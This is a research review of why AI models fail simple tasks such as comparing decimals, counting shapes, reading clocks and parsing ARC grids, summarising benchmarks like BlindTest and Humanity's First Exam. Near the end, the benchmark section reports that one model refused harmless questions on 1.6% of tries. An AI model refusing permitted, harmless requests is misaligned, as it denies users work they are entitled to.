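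A model can judge 9.11 to be larger than 9.8 even without a token for 11. Qwen2.5-7B splits numbers into single digits, so the first tokens after the decimal points are 1 and 8. Yet in a transcript printed in *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), it reasoned that 11 is greater than 8 and chose 9.11. One transcript doesn't show how common the error is. Children learning decimals make the same mistake.

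The split is also not enough on its own to produce the error. Sandoval (2025) tested five pairs of decimals on Llama 3.1 8B, which groups digits in threes, in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*. In every pair, comparing the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers gives the wrong answer. One prompt labeled the question "Q:" and the answer "A:", and the other was a plain question followed by "Answer:".

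| Pair | Plain format | Question-and-answer format |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | right | wrong |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | unclear | wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | right | right |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | right | right |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | right | right |

The numbers are split the same way in both formats, so the split can't explain why the answer changes. It also can't explain why the last three pairs came out right. Nor can a general habit of reading such numbers as dates or versions, since 8.12 comes after 8.7 on both readings. Associations with particular numbers would fit better, since the pairs that failed include 9.11 and two well-known versions of Apple's Mac operating system, 10.9 and 10.11. But this is speculation from five pairs, and Sandoval's 1,000 runs per format add little because the settings removed nearly all randomness from the answers. A more direct test would be to tell the model that the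 numbers are prices or lengths and check whether the error disappears.

Sandoval traces the error to attention heads in the tenth layer, but the paper contradicts itself about which heads the repair needs. It states in one place that all 32 are needed and in another that any eight even-numbered heads are enough.

Research on comparing quantities with units, such as lengths in millimetres and kilometres, also suggests that splitting plays a limited role. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found similar patterns in how Qwen3 and Olmo 3 make these comparisons, even though Qwen3 splits numbers into single digits and Olmo 3 mostly into groups of three. But all the numbers in the study had three digits after the decimal point, so the 9.11 problem could not arise.

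*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested how well models compare numbers written in different notations after being shown one worked example. The best open model with 7 or 8 billion parameters got 70% right, while GPT-4.1 got over 92%. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which split numbers into single digits, almost always chose the second number because they were copying the example.

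Written reasoning helps if the model takes the right steps. In a transcript from *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025), a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters compared 8.11 with 8.9 by rewriting 0.9 as 0.90, and answered correctly. The larger Qwen2.5-7B also wrote out its reasoning but skipped this step.

### Adding a number's size to its tokens

Two proposals from 2026 would give the model a number's size directly. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (Chetverina, 2026) proposes grouping digits from the right and marking each group with its size, so that 1234567 becomes 1m·234k·567. After the decimal point, the scheme pads each group with zeros to three digits. The fractional parts of 9.11 and 9.9 would become 110p and 900p, which makes it obvious that 9.9 is larger. The full version needs up to 10,000 new tokens, and the padding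 erases the difference between 0.1 and 0.10, which matters in scientific measurements. Chetverina has not yet tested the scheme on a model.

In *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) tested putting a special token before each number. The token's embedding is calculated from the number's value, and the usual digit tokens stay in place. When the model writes a number, the value isn't known yet, so a small additional network estimates the embedding from the model's activations. Training takes two passes per example instead of one.

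They trained small models with GPT-2's architecture from scratch on numbers of up to seven digits, including decimals, fractions and scientific notation. All the models used single-digit tokens. The table compares a standard model, whichever of their two versions did better overall, and NumeroLogic, an earlier method in which the model first writes how many digits the answer will have.

| Task | Standard model | NumeroLogic | Value token |
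|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 68.7% | 63.3% | 72.4% |
| Addition | 66.0% | 53.3% | 68.2% |
| Subtraction | 77.2% | 56.3% | 78.8% |
| Multiplication | 24.5% | 54.5% | 36.7% |
| Division, answer as a fraction | 46.4% | 31.2% | 64.6% |
| Division, whole-number answer | 73.9% | 0.6% | 70.9% |
| Remainder after division | 7.6% | 0.0% | 5.1% |

The value token helped most with multiplication and with division into fractions. It barely changed addition and made remainders slightly worse, perhaps because a remainder depends on a number's exact digits and hardly at all on its approximate size. NumeroLogic did much better at multiplication. It scored near zero on two kinds of division, which may mean it didn't train properly on them, so its overall average is a weak basis for comparison. The experiment doesn't show whether a value token would help a large model that has already learned about numbers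 from ordinary text.

### Why multiplication stays hard

The standard model in this experiment got 66.0% of additions right and 24.5% of multiplications. It received single digits in both cases, so the way the numbers were split can't explain the gap. Multiplication takes more work. Adding two five-digit numbers requires five column sums and their carries, while multiplying them requires 25 products of single digits. Before carrying, column *k* of the result is

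$$\sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j$$

where *a* and *b* are the digits of the two numbers, counted from 0 at the right. For 324 × 87332 = 28295568, that means 15 products spread over seven columns. A model that answers at once, without writing out intermediate results or calling a calculator, has to do all the work that determines the first digit in a single pass.

Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, provide good evidence that the calculation itself is the obstacle. They left Llama 3.1 8B and its three-digit tokens unchanged and added a small module after an early layer. The module reads the digits and the operation from the model's activations, computes the exact result and passes it back to the model. After training, accuracy was 98% to 99% on each of the four basic operations, including multiplication, with numbers of up to five digits. A module of the same size without a calculator did much worse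 with the same training data. So the digits could still be recovered from the tokens, and Llama mainly lacked a way to multiply them in one pass.

These experiments did not test the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear how often those models get long sums and products wrong without tools.

The way Llama splits numbers still affected the calculator module. Dietz and Klakow first lined up the digits from the right, as people do on paper, which caused serious problems because Llama groups digits from the left. The module worked once they lined up the digits from the left.

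## Do images and grids cause the same kind of failure?

Pictures also reach a model in pieces, but the pieces carry more information than text tokens do. The software resizes the picture if necessary and cuts it into small squares called image patches. A vision encoder network turns each patch into a list of numbers, and a connecting layer converts these lists into the same form as token embeddings. The language model then processes the results, called visual tokens, together with the words of the question.

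The encoder calculates a patch's numbers from the pixels, whereas a text token's number is only a label, so a small change in the picture can still change what the language model receives. But images have a different handicap. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) points out that the visual tokens come before the question in most current models. Each token can draw only on what precedes it, so the model has to process the picture before it can use the question to determine which details matter.

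### How small is a small gap?

*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (Pang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model Qwen3-VL cuts pictures into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and merges each block of four into one visual token. Each token therefore covers 32 × 32 pixels.

BlindTest, the 2024 benchmark that made this kind of failure widely known, shows what that means for fine detail. In one of its tasks, a model has to decide whether two filled circles touch. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, drew some of these pictures 384 pixels wide, with circles a seventh of that width and a gap of 5% of the diameter:

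$$384 \times \tfrac{1}{7} \times 0.05 \approx 2.7 \text{ pixels}$$

With Qwen3-VL's patches, this gap is less than a tenth of the width of one visual token. The thinnest lines in another task are 1.9 pixels wide at this picture size, so one that runs straight across a token covers 6% of its pixels. The detail is still in the input, but it has to be preserved in a list of numbers that also describes everything else in the square.

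Resizing an image can destroy detail. If the software shrinks a photograph from 4,000 to 1,000 pixels across, a 3-pixel gap becomes 0.75 pixels wide. No pixel can lie wholly inside the gap, so a white gap between black circles turns grey, and a narrower one almost disappears.

Lost pixels don't seem to explain most of BlindTest's errors, though. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues drew the same scenes at three sizes, and models did about equally well at all three, even though the 2.7-pixel gap grew to 8.3 pixels in the largest. But a model that shrinks every picture to one size would receive much the same input each time, which weakens this evidence.

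### Crossing lines, touching circles and counting

BlindTest evaluated four leading models from 2024 on seven kinds of task that people solve at a glance. The table splits the task of counting overlapping shapes into circles and pentagons.

| Task | Guessing | Average of four models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often do two lines cross? | 33% | 57% | 75% |
| Do two circles touch or overlap? | 50% | 87% | 91% |
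| Which letter has a circle around it? | 6% | 79% | 88% |
| Count overlapping circles | 20% | 39% | 66% |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20% | 31% | 78% |
| Count nested squares | 25% | 75% | 92% |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 5% | 47% | 74% |
| Count the coloured paths between two stations | 33% | 49% | 58% |

More space between the shapes removed many of the errors. When the circles no longer overlapped, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at counting them rose from 66% to 100%. On the circled-letter task, it reached 95% with three extra spaces between letters. Crowding is not the whole explanation, because filling the cells of a grid with words made the picture busier but raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 26% to 53%. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest that the models are more familiar with tables that contain text.

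Models have improved since then, though unevenly. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, tested eight models on 2,876 questions in November 2026. Three people had to answer each question correctly on their own before it could enter the benchmark. These are the results of the two best models on some of the skills:

| Skill | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen-3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising shapes | 90% | 84% |
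| Tracing lines | 84% | 80% |
| Recognising mirror images | 80% | 78% |
| Recognising contours | 69% | 54% |
| Reading single characters | 54% | 67% |
| Counting | 27.5% | 23% |
| All questions | 66% | 64% |

These scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Su and colleagues removed questions that were easy for models, which lowers the scores, and counted a question as solved if at least one of three attempts was right, which raises them. The line-tracing percentages imply that the test had only 25 questions, so that score is also imprecise.

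Counting is the models' clearest weakness, but some of the counting questions are also hard for people. One is to count the rings that have exactly the same colour as a marked ring. The correct answer is 106, and the models' answers ranged from 16 to 171. A person could get it right only by working slowly and perhaps crossing off rings, so part of the low score reflects the difficulty of keeping a long count, as with the long texts in SyntaxBench.

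Written reasoning helps less with images than with letters. In 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 73% on BlindTest, and its reasoning version scored 72%. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) attributes 73% of wrong answers to visual perception and found small or negligible gains from more thinking on visual tasks. Spelling out a word gives the model its separate letters, but describing a picture only repeats what the model has already extracted from it, including any mistakes.

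### Reading a clock

Clock hands are large, so reading a clock doesn't test whether a model can see fine detail. On ClockBench, a set of analogue clocks, the best model scored 13.3% in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. On a later leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 235B is first with 39.4%, compared with 90.7% for people. The version of that model that writes a reasoning trace scored only 14.4%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the best model at 50.1%.

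*How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, by the blogger synthsentience (2026), helps explain why clocks are so hard. It describes a series of small experiments on Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 that separate the steps of reading a clock. One used a half-circle of letters and a single pointer. When the pointer reached the letters, Opus named the right one in all 185 trials. When it stopped three-quarters of the way there, Opus was right 51% of the time, and its worst answer was 165 degrees off. A short pointer is no harder to see than a long one, so the model apparently had trouble extending the line to the letter, which is what the short hour hand of a clock requires.

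With longer hands alone, both models read only 29 of 50 clocks correctly, partly because they now confused the two hands. With a red hour hand and a blue minute hand, and a prompt that explained the colours, Sonnet got 43 right and Opus 38, and the confusion almost disappeared. The models still read 7:45 as 8:45 because the hour hand was closer to the 8. When synthsentience added the rule that the hour is the last numeral the hand has passed, both models read 11:40 correctly but began to read 1:15 as 12:15.

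A model can therefore give the wrong time because of a mistake in seeing the clock, telling the hands apart or applying the rule. The percentages are rough because the 50 trials covered only ten different times, but they changed enough after each intervention to show that these are separate problems.

Familiarity also affects how well models read images. Advertisements usually show watches at 10:10, and *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered "10:10" for 73% of photographs of real clocks, whatever time they showed. In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, Fu, González and colleagues (2025) suspect that training sets contain too few clocks showing other times.

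### Lost, or encoded and not used?

You can't tell from a wrong answer whether the vision encoder missed the detail or the language model failed to use it. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained linear probes on the output of the vision encoders in two small open models. The probes identified whether two circles touched and how often two lines crossed with at least 99.47% accuracy, so the patches had not hidden the detail in these two tasks. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) found a similar result for charts. Probes could recover the positions of data points perfectly from the vision encoders of three models, but less well from the language models that those encoders feed into.

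Veikherman and colleagues estimated how many of a model's errors on ordinary photographs occur even though it has encoded the information needed to answer. They asked LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with 7 billion parameters, about the colour, material or shape of an object, such as a traffic light. For each wrong answer, they applied the logit lens to the visual tokens covering the object, which gave a ranking of words for each token. A probe then used the rankings to judge whether the model had encoded both the object and its correct attribute. By this measure, the model had encoded both in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's.

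Since a probe can be fooled, they also calculated a lower bound. Let *m* be the share of errors where the probe finds no evidence, and *m*₋ the same share after a change that makes the object harder to see, such as blurring. The share of errors with usable evidence is then at least

$$1 - \frac{m}{m_-}$$

If the probe often gives a positive result even for blurred pictures, *m*₋ is small and the bound falls. The bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. Both assume that blurred pictures adequately represent pictures whose information the model failed to encode. An intervention supports the result, since increasing the model's attention to the object corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it had not. But the colour of a traffic light fills many pixels, so these figures provide little evidence about hairline gaps.

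Pang and colleagues removed the patch problem by training a small model on pictures of Go boards in which each stone was exactly as large as one patch. The model learned to count up to 99 characters in text but only up to 49 black stones in pictures. With 50 or more stones, it never gave the right number, even though a probe could still identify which patches contained a black stone. Adding up the probe's outputs gave the correct total for as many as 120 stones.

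The researchers added up that total themselves, so it shows only that each stone was visible to the model. A second test gives stronger evidence: the model was more than 70% accurate at judging whether a board and a text contained equally many items, at quantities it could not name. It represented the amount to some degree but lacked the link from pictures to number words, perhaps because its training had never covered that link beyond 49. Qwen3-VL-32B showed a similar pattern on smaller boards, with more noise in the earlier steps.

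Information can also be lost at different points in the same model. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) marked a shape or a point in one picture and asked models to choose its match from four candidates in a second picture. When the match was an exact copy of a squiggle, Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 41% of the time, while a probe at the position where the model answers reached 64%. Removing or amplifying the signal the probe read barely changed the answers, so the model was evidently not using it.

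When the task was to match parts of real photographs, such as the same body part on two different animals, the correct match could be read from the visual tokens but never reached the position where the model gives its answer. Zhang retrained only 32 attention heads, about 0.02% of the model's parameters, and accuracy on these photographs rose by 25 to 28 points. Such a gain would be very unlikely if the encoder had discarded the information.

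### Five-legged dogs

Models also give the usual answer when the picture shows something unusual. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, added a leg to pictures of animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo and a row to game boards. Five leading models of early 2025 answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but averaged 17% across all the altered ones and 2.5% on mammals with five legs. About three-quarters of all answers would have been correct for the normal version. Changing the resolution made little difference.

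*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea with newer models and 554 pairs of pictures. People had a few seconds per picture and chose among four answers.

| | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B (best model shown on altered pictures) | – | 64.6% |

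The human figures are somewhat higher than an individual would score, because they are majority votes of 25 participants, but the gap between people and models is far too wide for that to explain. Of the models' errors on altered pictures, 77% gave the normal count, whereas ordinary miscounting would have spread them over several numbers. Models were worst at noticing missing parts. They gave the normal count for about 65% of pictures with parts removed and for 22% to 36% of those with parts added.

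The picture itself triggers the habit of giving the normal count. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, but blurring everything except the parts to count raised average accuracy by 4.3 points. Warning the models that some pictures were altered raised it by the same amount, and thinking mode raised it by 3.8 points in the four models that Alzahrani and colleagues tried it on. All three gains are small. The models also attended less to the relevant parts when they gave the normal count, so in many of these errors the model probably encoded the detail but didn't use it.

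The same thing happens with writing in pictures. One picture in HumanSightBench has a jagged speech bubble containing the nonsense word "cirto". Four models each read it three times, and all twelve answers were "grito", Spanish for "shout". The five rings of the Olympic logo also affect how models count circles. When Gemini 1.5 miscounted overlapping circles in BlindTest images with more than five, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time.

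### Grids written as rows of digits

Models receive some visual puzzles as text. The best-known are from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Developers usually write each colour as a digit and each row as a line.

Writing a grid this way separates cells that belong together. Suppose that every digit is one token and that a space or line break, also one token, follows it. In a grid *W* cells wide, the cell in row *r* and column *c*, both counted from 0, is then at position

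$$t(r,c) = 2Wr + 2c$$

A cell's right-hand neighbour is 2 tokens away, but the neighbour below is 2*W* tokens away, where *W* is the grid's width in cells. In a grid 30 cells wide, that is 60 tokens. A vertical line, which people see at once, becomes the same digit repeated every 60 tokens, and the model has to track that interval exactly.

GPT-4 solved only 13 of 50 of the simplest ARC puzzles in text form, according to *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, announced in December 2024, solved 366 of 400 puzzles. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, the blogger anokas compared models' results with grid size. Every model did worse on larger grids, and o3 improved mainly by handling larger grids than earlier models could. In a separate study with about ten participants per puzzle, people's success did not depend on grid size.

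Larger puzzles might also need harder reasoning, so anokas took 39 puzzles that the smaller model o1-mini had solved and doubled every row and column, which left the rule essentially the same. o1-mini solved only 8 of the enlarged versions. Some of that drop was chance, since the model had solved only 39 of 57 previously solved puzzles when anokas tried them again. At that rate it would have failed about a third of the 39 at their original size, but it failed four-fifths of the enlarged ones. The test does not show whether the model had trouble reading the enlarged puzzles or writing the answers, which were four times as long and would be wrong if the model skipped a single row.

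A grid's text format can change without changing the grid's size. Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025), in *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the grids of five puzzles in several formats and scored how accurately it located the shapes. The model placed a dot one column too far to the right when the text listed the grid row by row, and placed other dots one row off when the text listed it column by column. Each line began with a label, such as "R1" for a row or "A" for a column. The model got the labelled coordinate right but miscounted the position along the line, where no separators divided the digits.

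The model averaged 86 points when grids were written as lists with brackets and commas, and 78 when they were written as bare columns. It averaged only 43 to 60 on pictures of the same grids with a coordinate label in each coloured cell, so it did worst with the format that is easiest for people. Wen and colleagues blame a mismatch between cells and image patches, and recommend cells about one and a half patches wide. Their data can't support such a precise recommendation, because the score for one puzzle fell from 90 to 50 when they ran that cell size a second time.

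On one puzzle, a model applied the rules it had worked out more accurately when given text and a picture together, producing grids that were typically 69% correct, compared with 42% for the picture alone. Format still affects newer systems, but less. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), which describes an ARC solver, compared nine text formats, found comma-separated rows best, and estimated that a poor choice reduced performance by around 10%.

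### How far the parallel with tokens holds

Failures on grid puzzles are the most similar to failures on letter tasks. Models get different results on the same puzzle when its format changes, which is the test for a representation failure. But the mechanism is different, because the model receives every digit in the grid and only has trouble recovering how they are arranged. This is more like the trouble models have aligning the columns of a text table than their trouble with the letters of "strawberry".

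Image tasks fit the definition less well than letter tasks do. Enlarging a picture is the equivalent of putting spaces between letters, and it changed the results little in the tests by Rahmanzadehgervi and by Vo. Moving the shapes apart helped a great deal, but it also changed the picture itself. Dividing an image into patches and resizing it can hide a fine line, but in the open models that researchers have probed, most of the information survived the encoder. Image failures resemble letter-counting failures more closely after the input stage. In both cases, a probe can often read a fact inside the model that the model's answer contradicts, and when the model is wrong, it tends to give the answer that is usually correct.

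## How often do the strongest models still fail at easy tasks?

The five best models of late 2026 are right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try at easy questions that were chosen because some model had failed them. These figures come from *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers published in November 2026. The exam has 544 prompts, 316 of them with a picture, and covers skills such as counting objects, editing strings of characters and following a drawn arrow. The researchers gave each of 18 models every prompt six times, without tools such as web search or code execution.

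The study's main question was whether a model gets an easy task right every time. On the stricter measure used to answer it, the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%.

### What counts as easy

The researchers started from social media posts that showed leading models failing at simple tasks. They sorted such failures into 23 skills and wrote new questions for each. A question had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a wrong answer had to look absurd coming from a model that can do far harder things. At least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also had to get the question wrong at least once in four tries.

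Each original question has three variants that change the names, order or layout but need the same skill, making a family of four prompts. For example, one question shows words in coloured letters and asks for the colour of the second letter of each word. Its variants ask for the colours of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, every vowel in a phrase, and the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. Each variant, like the original question, had to make at least one model fail.

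Four people answered every original question with pen and paper, without a calculator or a search engine. The researchers dropped 64 of 315 families because fewer than three of the four people solved the original question. They dropped another 115 for problems such as ambiguous wording, unclear pictures or wrong reference answers. That left 136 families covering 20 skills.

People also get some of these easy questions wrong. On the questions that remained, individuals were right 90.8% of the time, and 12 of the 18 models did better than that on a single try. The human figure is slightly too high, because the researchers kept only questions that most of these people had solved. Many human errors were slips. On one question the researchers dropped, three of the four people left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence.

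### One right answer and sixteen in a row

Let *c* be the number of right answers a model gives in its six tries at a prompt. The usual score, pass@1, is the chance that one try is right. A stricter score, pass^4, is the chance that four tries picked at random from the six are all right. (The caret is part of the name and does not mean a power.)

$$\text{pass@}1 = \frac{c}{6}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}4 = \frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

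There are 15 ways to pick four tries from six. If the model was right on five of the six tries, 5 of the 15 picks avoid the wrong answer, so pass@1 is 83% but pass^4 is 33%. With three or fewer right answers, pass^4 is zero.

The exam's main score, family pass^4, multiplies the results for the four prompts in a family:

$$\text{family pass}^{\wedge}4 = \prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

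A family's score is the chance that 16 tries, four at each prompt, all succeed. One wrong answer in a family's 24 tries lowers its score from 100% to 33%. A model's overall score is the average over the 136 families.

Such a measure punishes small error rates heavily. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If every try had the same independent chance of success, all 16 would succeed with a probability of

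$$0.978^{16} \approx 0.70$$

Astra actually scored 92.4%. The table makes the same comparison for other models.

| Model | One try | 16 tries, if errors were independent | 16 tries, actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
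| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 1% | 25.6% |

The actual scores are higher because the errors are concentrated on a few prompts, which leaves the other families without errors. Astra's published scores are precise enough to reconstruct this pattern. It gave 73 wrong answers in 3,264 tries, and the only breakdown that fits all its scores is that it failed eleven prompts on all six tries, one prompt on five tries and two prompts once each. These 14 prompts belong to 11 families. If the 73 errors had fallen on 73 different prompts, they would have affected at least 19 families.

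Most other models were less consistent in their mistakes. On average across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from prompts that a model failed every time, and the rest from prompts that it sometimes got right.

### Can the models do the tasks they fail?

The researchers conclude that leading models rarely fail for lack of ability, since nearly all the models solved nearly every family at least once. That standard is very low, because a model can meet it with one right answer in 16 tries across four prompts. Astra met it in every family but never solved eleven of the prompts.

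The way failures are spread within families is better evidence for their conclusion. For each of the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families where the model failed at all, its failures were all on one prompt, and it solved the other three on all six tries. A model that could not match colours to letters would fail all four prompts in the neon-sign family. The failures usually come from something particular to one prompt.

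Models from different companies often fail the same prompt. In one family of four prompts about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models answered it wrong in 78 of 108 tries, but gave only 11 wrong answers to the other three prompts combined. An awkward detail in the prompt or a mistake in the reference answer could cause this. The researchers had checked this family by hand, and an AI judge found that only 3% of all wrong answers might be defensible. Still, 3% is about 170 answers, roughly what one or two faulty prompts would produce if all 18 models failed them every time. One or two faulty prompts would hardly change most models' scores, but they could matter for Astra, which always fails only eleven prompts.

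Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives more examples of shared errors, from a visual test that the AI company built with Scale AI. One picture shows a long shelf of law journals, and the question is whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered three times that there was too little space. Another question is where a traveller in a painting entered the scene. All three models answered "the lower-left side" every time. The reference answer is "the bottom edge", a small difference on which to call them wrong. Elorian chose these examples to illustrate failures, so they don't show how common such errors are.

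### Which tasks go wrong

The 20 skills fall into four broad categories. The mathematical and algorithmic category contains most of the character-level tasks, such as reversing strings, along with arithmetic, sorting and strict formatting instructions. The table shows family pass^4 at each model's highest reasoning setting.

| Category | Families | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
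|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical and algorithmic | 40 | 98.3% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 83.3% | 70.3% |
| Reasoning and language | 18 | 88.9% | 83.3% | 83.7% | 83.3% | 37.8% |
| Spatial and positional | 27 | 90.1% | 86.4% | 73.1% | 74.3% | 31.0% |
| Vision | 51 | 90.2% | 77.3% | 69.9% | 62.4% | 26.1% |

Most models do worst on vision. Astra is an exception, with almost equal scores in the last three categories. Its 88.9% for reasoning and language means it failed two of 18 families, so which category it scored lowest in is largely a matter of chance.

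To find the causes of the errors, the researchers had Claude Fable 5.2 read one wrong answer from each combination of model and prompt that produced any. It attributed 73% of these answers to errors in visual perception, mainly misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all the answers it read) and miscounted objects (23%). In 40% of the answers, the model was close, either off by one or wrong about a single element. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, played a role in 16%.

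These labels are approximate because the judge was one of the models under test and the researchers only spot-checked its work. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, assigned the same cause in 84% of cases and classified 72% of errors as visual. More importantly, the share of visual errors mostly describes weaker models. The two lowest-scoring models gave a third of all wrong answers, while the five best gave 9%. Prompts with pictures also make up 58% of the exam, so they would have produced most of the errors even if the models had failed equally often on text.

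Some of the other errors are unrelated to perception. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle and ignored the changed detail. The judge also found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text, 111 of them from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

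A few failures were refusals or unfinished answers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of tries, which counted as failures because the questions were harmless. Without these refusals, it would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached its token limit before answering on 2.0% of tries.

### What more reasoning changes

Most of these models let users choose how much the model reasons before it answers. More reasoning helps greatly with symbols but little with pictures, most clearly for Gemini 4 Carbon. The table gives family pass^4 at the low setting and at each model's highest setting.

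| Category | Carbon, low | Carbon, high | Astra, low | Astra, highest | Neon, low | Neon, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical and algorithmic | 55.1% | 97.5% | 57.2% | 98.3% | 95.8% | 97.5% |
| Reasoning and language | 63.1% | 83.7% | 88.9% | 88.9% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| Spatial and positional | 67.9% | 73.1% | 72.3% | 90.1% | 81.5% | 86.4% |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% | 83.7% | 90.2% | 81.8% | 77.3% |
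| Average reasoning tokens | 29 | 6,616 | 14 | 204 | 787 | 9,852 |

Carbon and Astra did worse on mathematical and algorithmic tasks than on pictures at low effort, but worse on pictures at high effort. Someone using a model's fast, cheap setting could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about its weaknesses from someone using its slow one.

Gemini 4 Neon gained almost nothing overall, probably because its low setting already allows a good deal of reasoning. Companies count these tokens differently, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but 787 tokens are plenty for taking a sentence apart letter by letter, which is hard to do in 14 or 29.

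With no reasoning tokens, the older Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 2.2% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, compared with 56.5% at low reasoning effort and 69.6% at high effort. On vision tasks, a little reasoning helped but more did not: it scored 14.9% with no reasoning tokens, 30.5% at low effort and 29.2% at high effort.

Raising reasoning effort from low to the highest level improved the 18 models' average score by 26.0 points for editing strings and 28.5 for strict format instructions. It added 5.7 points for reading text in pictures, 2.0 for following arrows and 1.9 for counting objects. The gain on strings doesn't show that tokenization caused the errors at low effort, because reasoning helps with any task that takes several steps, not just those where models need to spell out what their tokens hide. The largest gain, 29.7 points, was in logical deduction, where no letters are hidden,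 though the exam has only two families of this kind.

### What people find hard

People and models tend to struggle with different parts of the exam. Across the 19 skills with at least five original questions, the rank correlation between people's accuracy and models' accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures, two of the easiest skills for people, were among the hardest for models. Models did better than people on the mathematical and algorithmic questions (98% correct versus 76%) but scored about the same on the vision questions (83% versus 84%).

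The human figures cover all 315 original questions, including those the researchers later removed because too many people failed them, while the model figures cover the 136 that remained. Only the order of the skills is therefore comparable, not the percentages. The five models used to help select the questions ran on all 315 and showed the same order of broad categories.

The way the researchers chose questions may have strengthened the negative correlation between human and model accuracy. They needed questions that some model would fail. A simple question is enough where models are weak, as with pictures, but where they are strong, as with logic, the writer may need a longer or more intricate question, which more people will also get wrong. Choosing questions this way could produce a negative correlation even if human and model accuracy were unrelated in ordinary tasks.

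Among the questions that stayed in the exam, the number of people who solved a question did not help predict whether models would fail it. Models were right on 89% of the questions that all four people had solved and on 93% of those that three had solved. This is a weak test, because with only four people per question, one careless mistake can move a question from the first group to the second. It also doesn't measure which questions people expect models to find hard.

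The exam's main score has no human equivalent because nobody took the same questions repeatedly. If each human answer had an independent 90.8% chance of being right, people would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. But their errors may cluster as Astra's do, so it is unclear whether people would be more reliable than the best models.

### How far the selection of questions matters

This exam is probably harder than ordinary use because the researchers kept only prompts that some model had failed, so a 2% error rate on it does not mean that a model gets 2% of everyday easy questions wrong. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so their failures could not have influenced that first selection. But the researchers used answers from models under test to look for faulty questions and to choose which variant to drop.

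The failure rate can change a lot with the choice of questions. GPT-6 Astra was right on 96.8% of single tries on this exam but solved only 66% of HumanSightBench, whose visual questions focus on what models do poorly.

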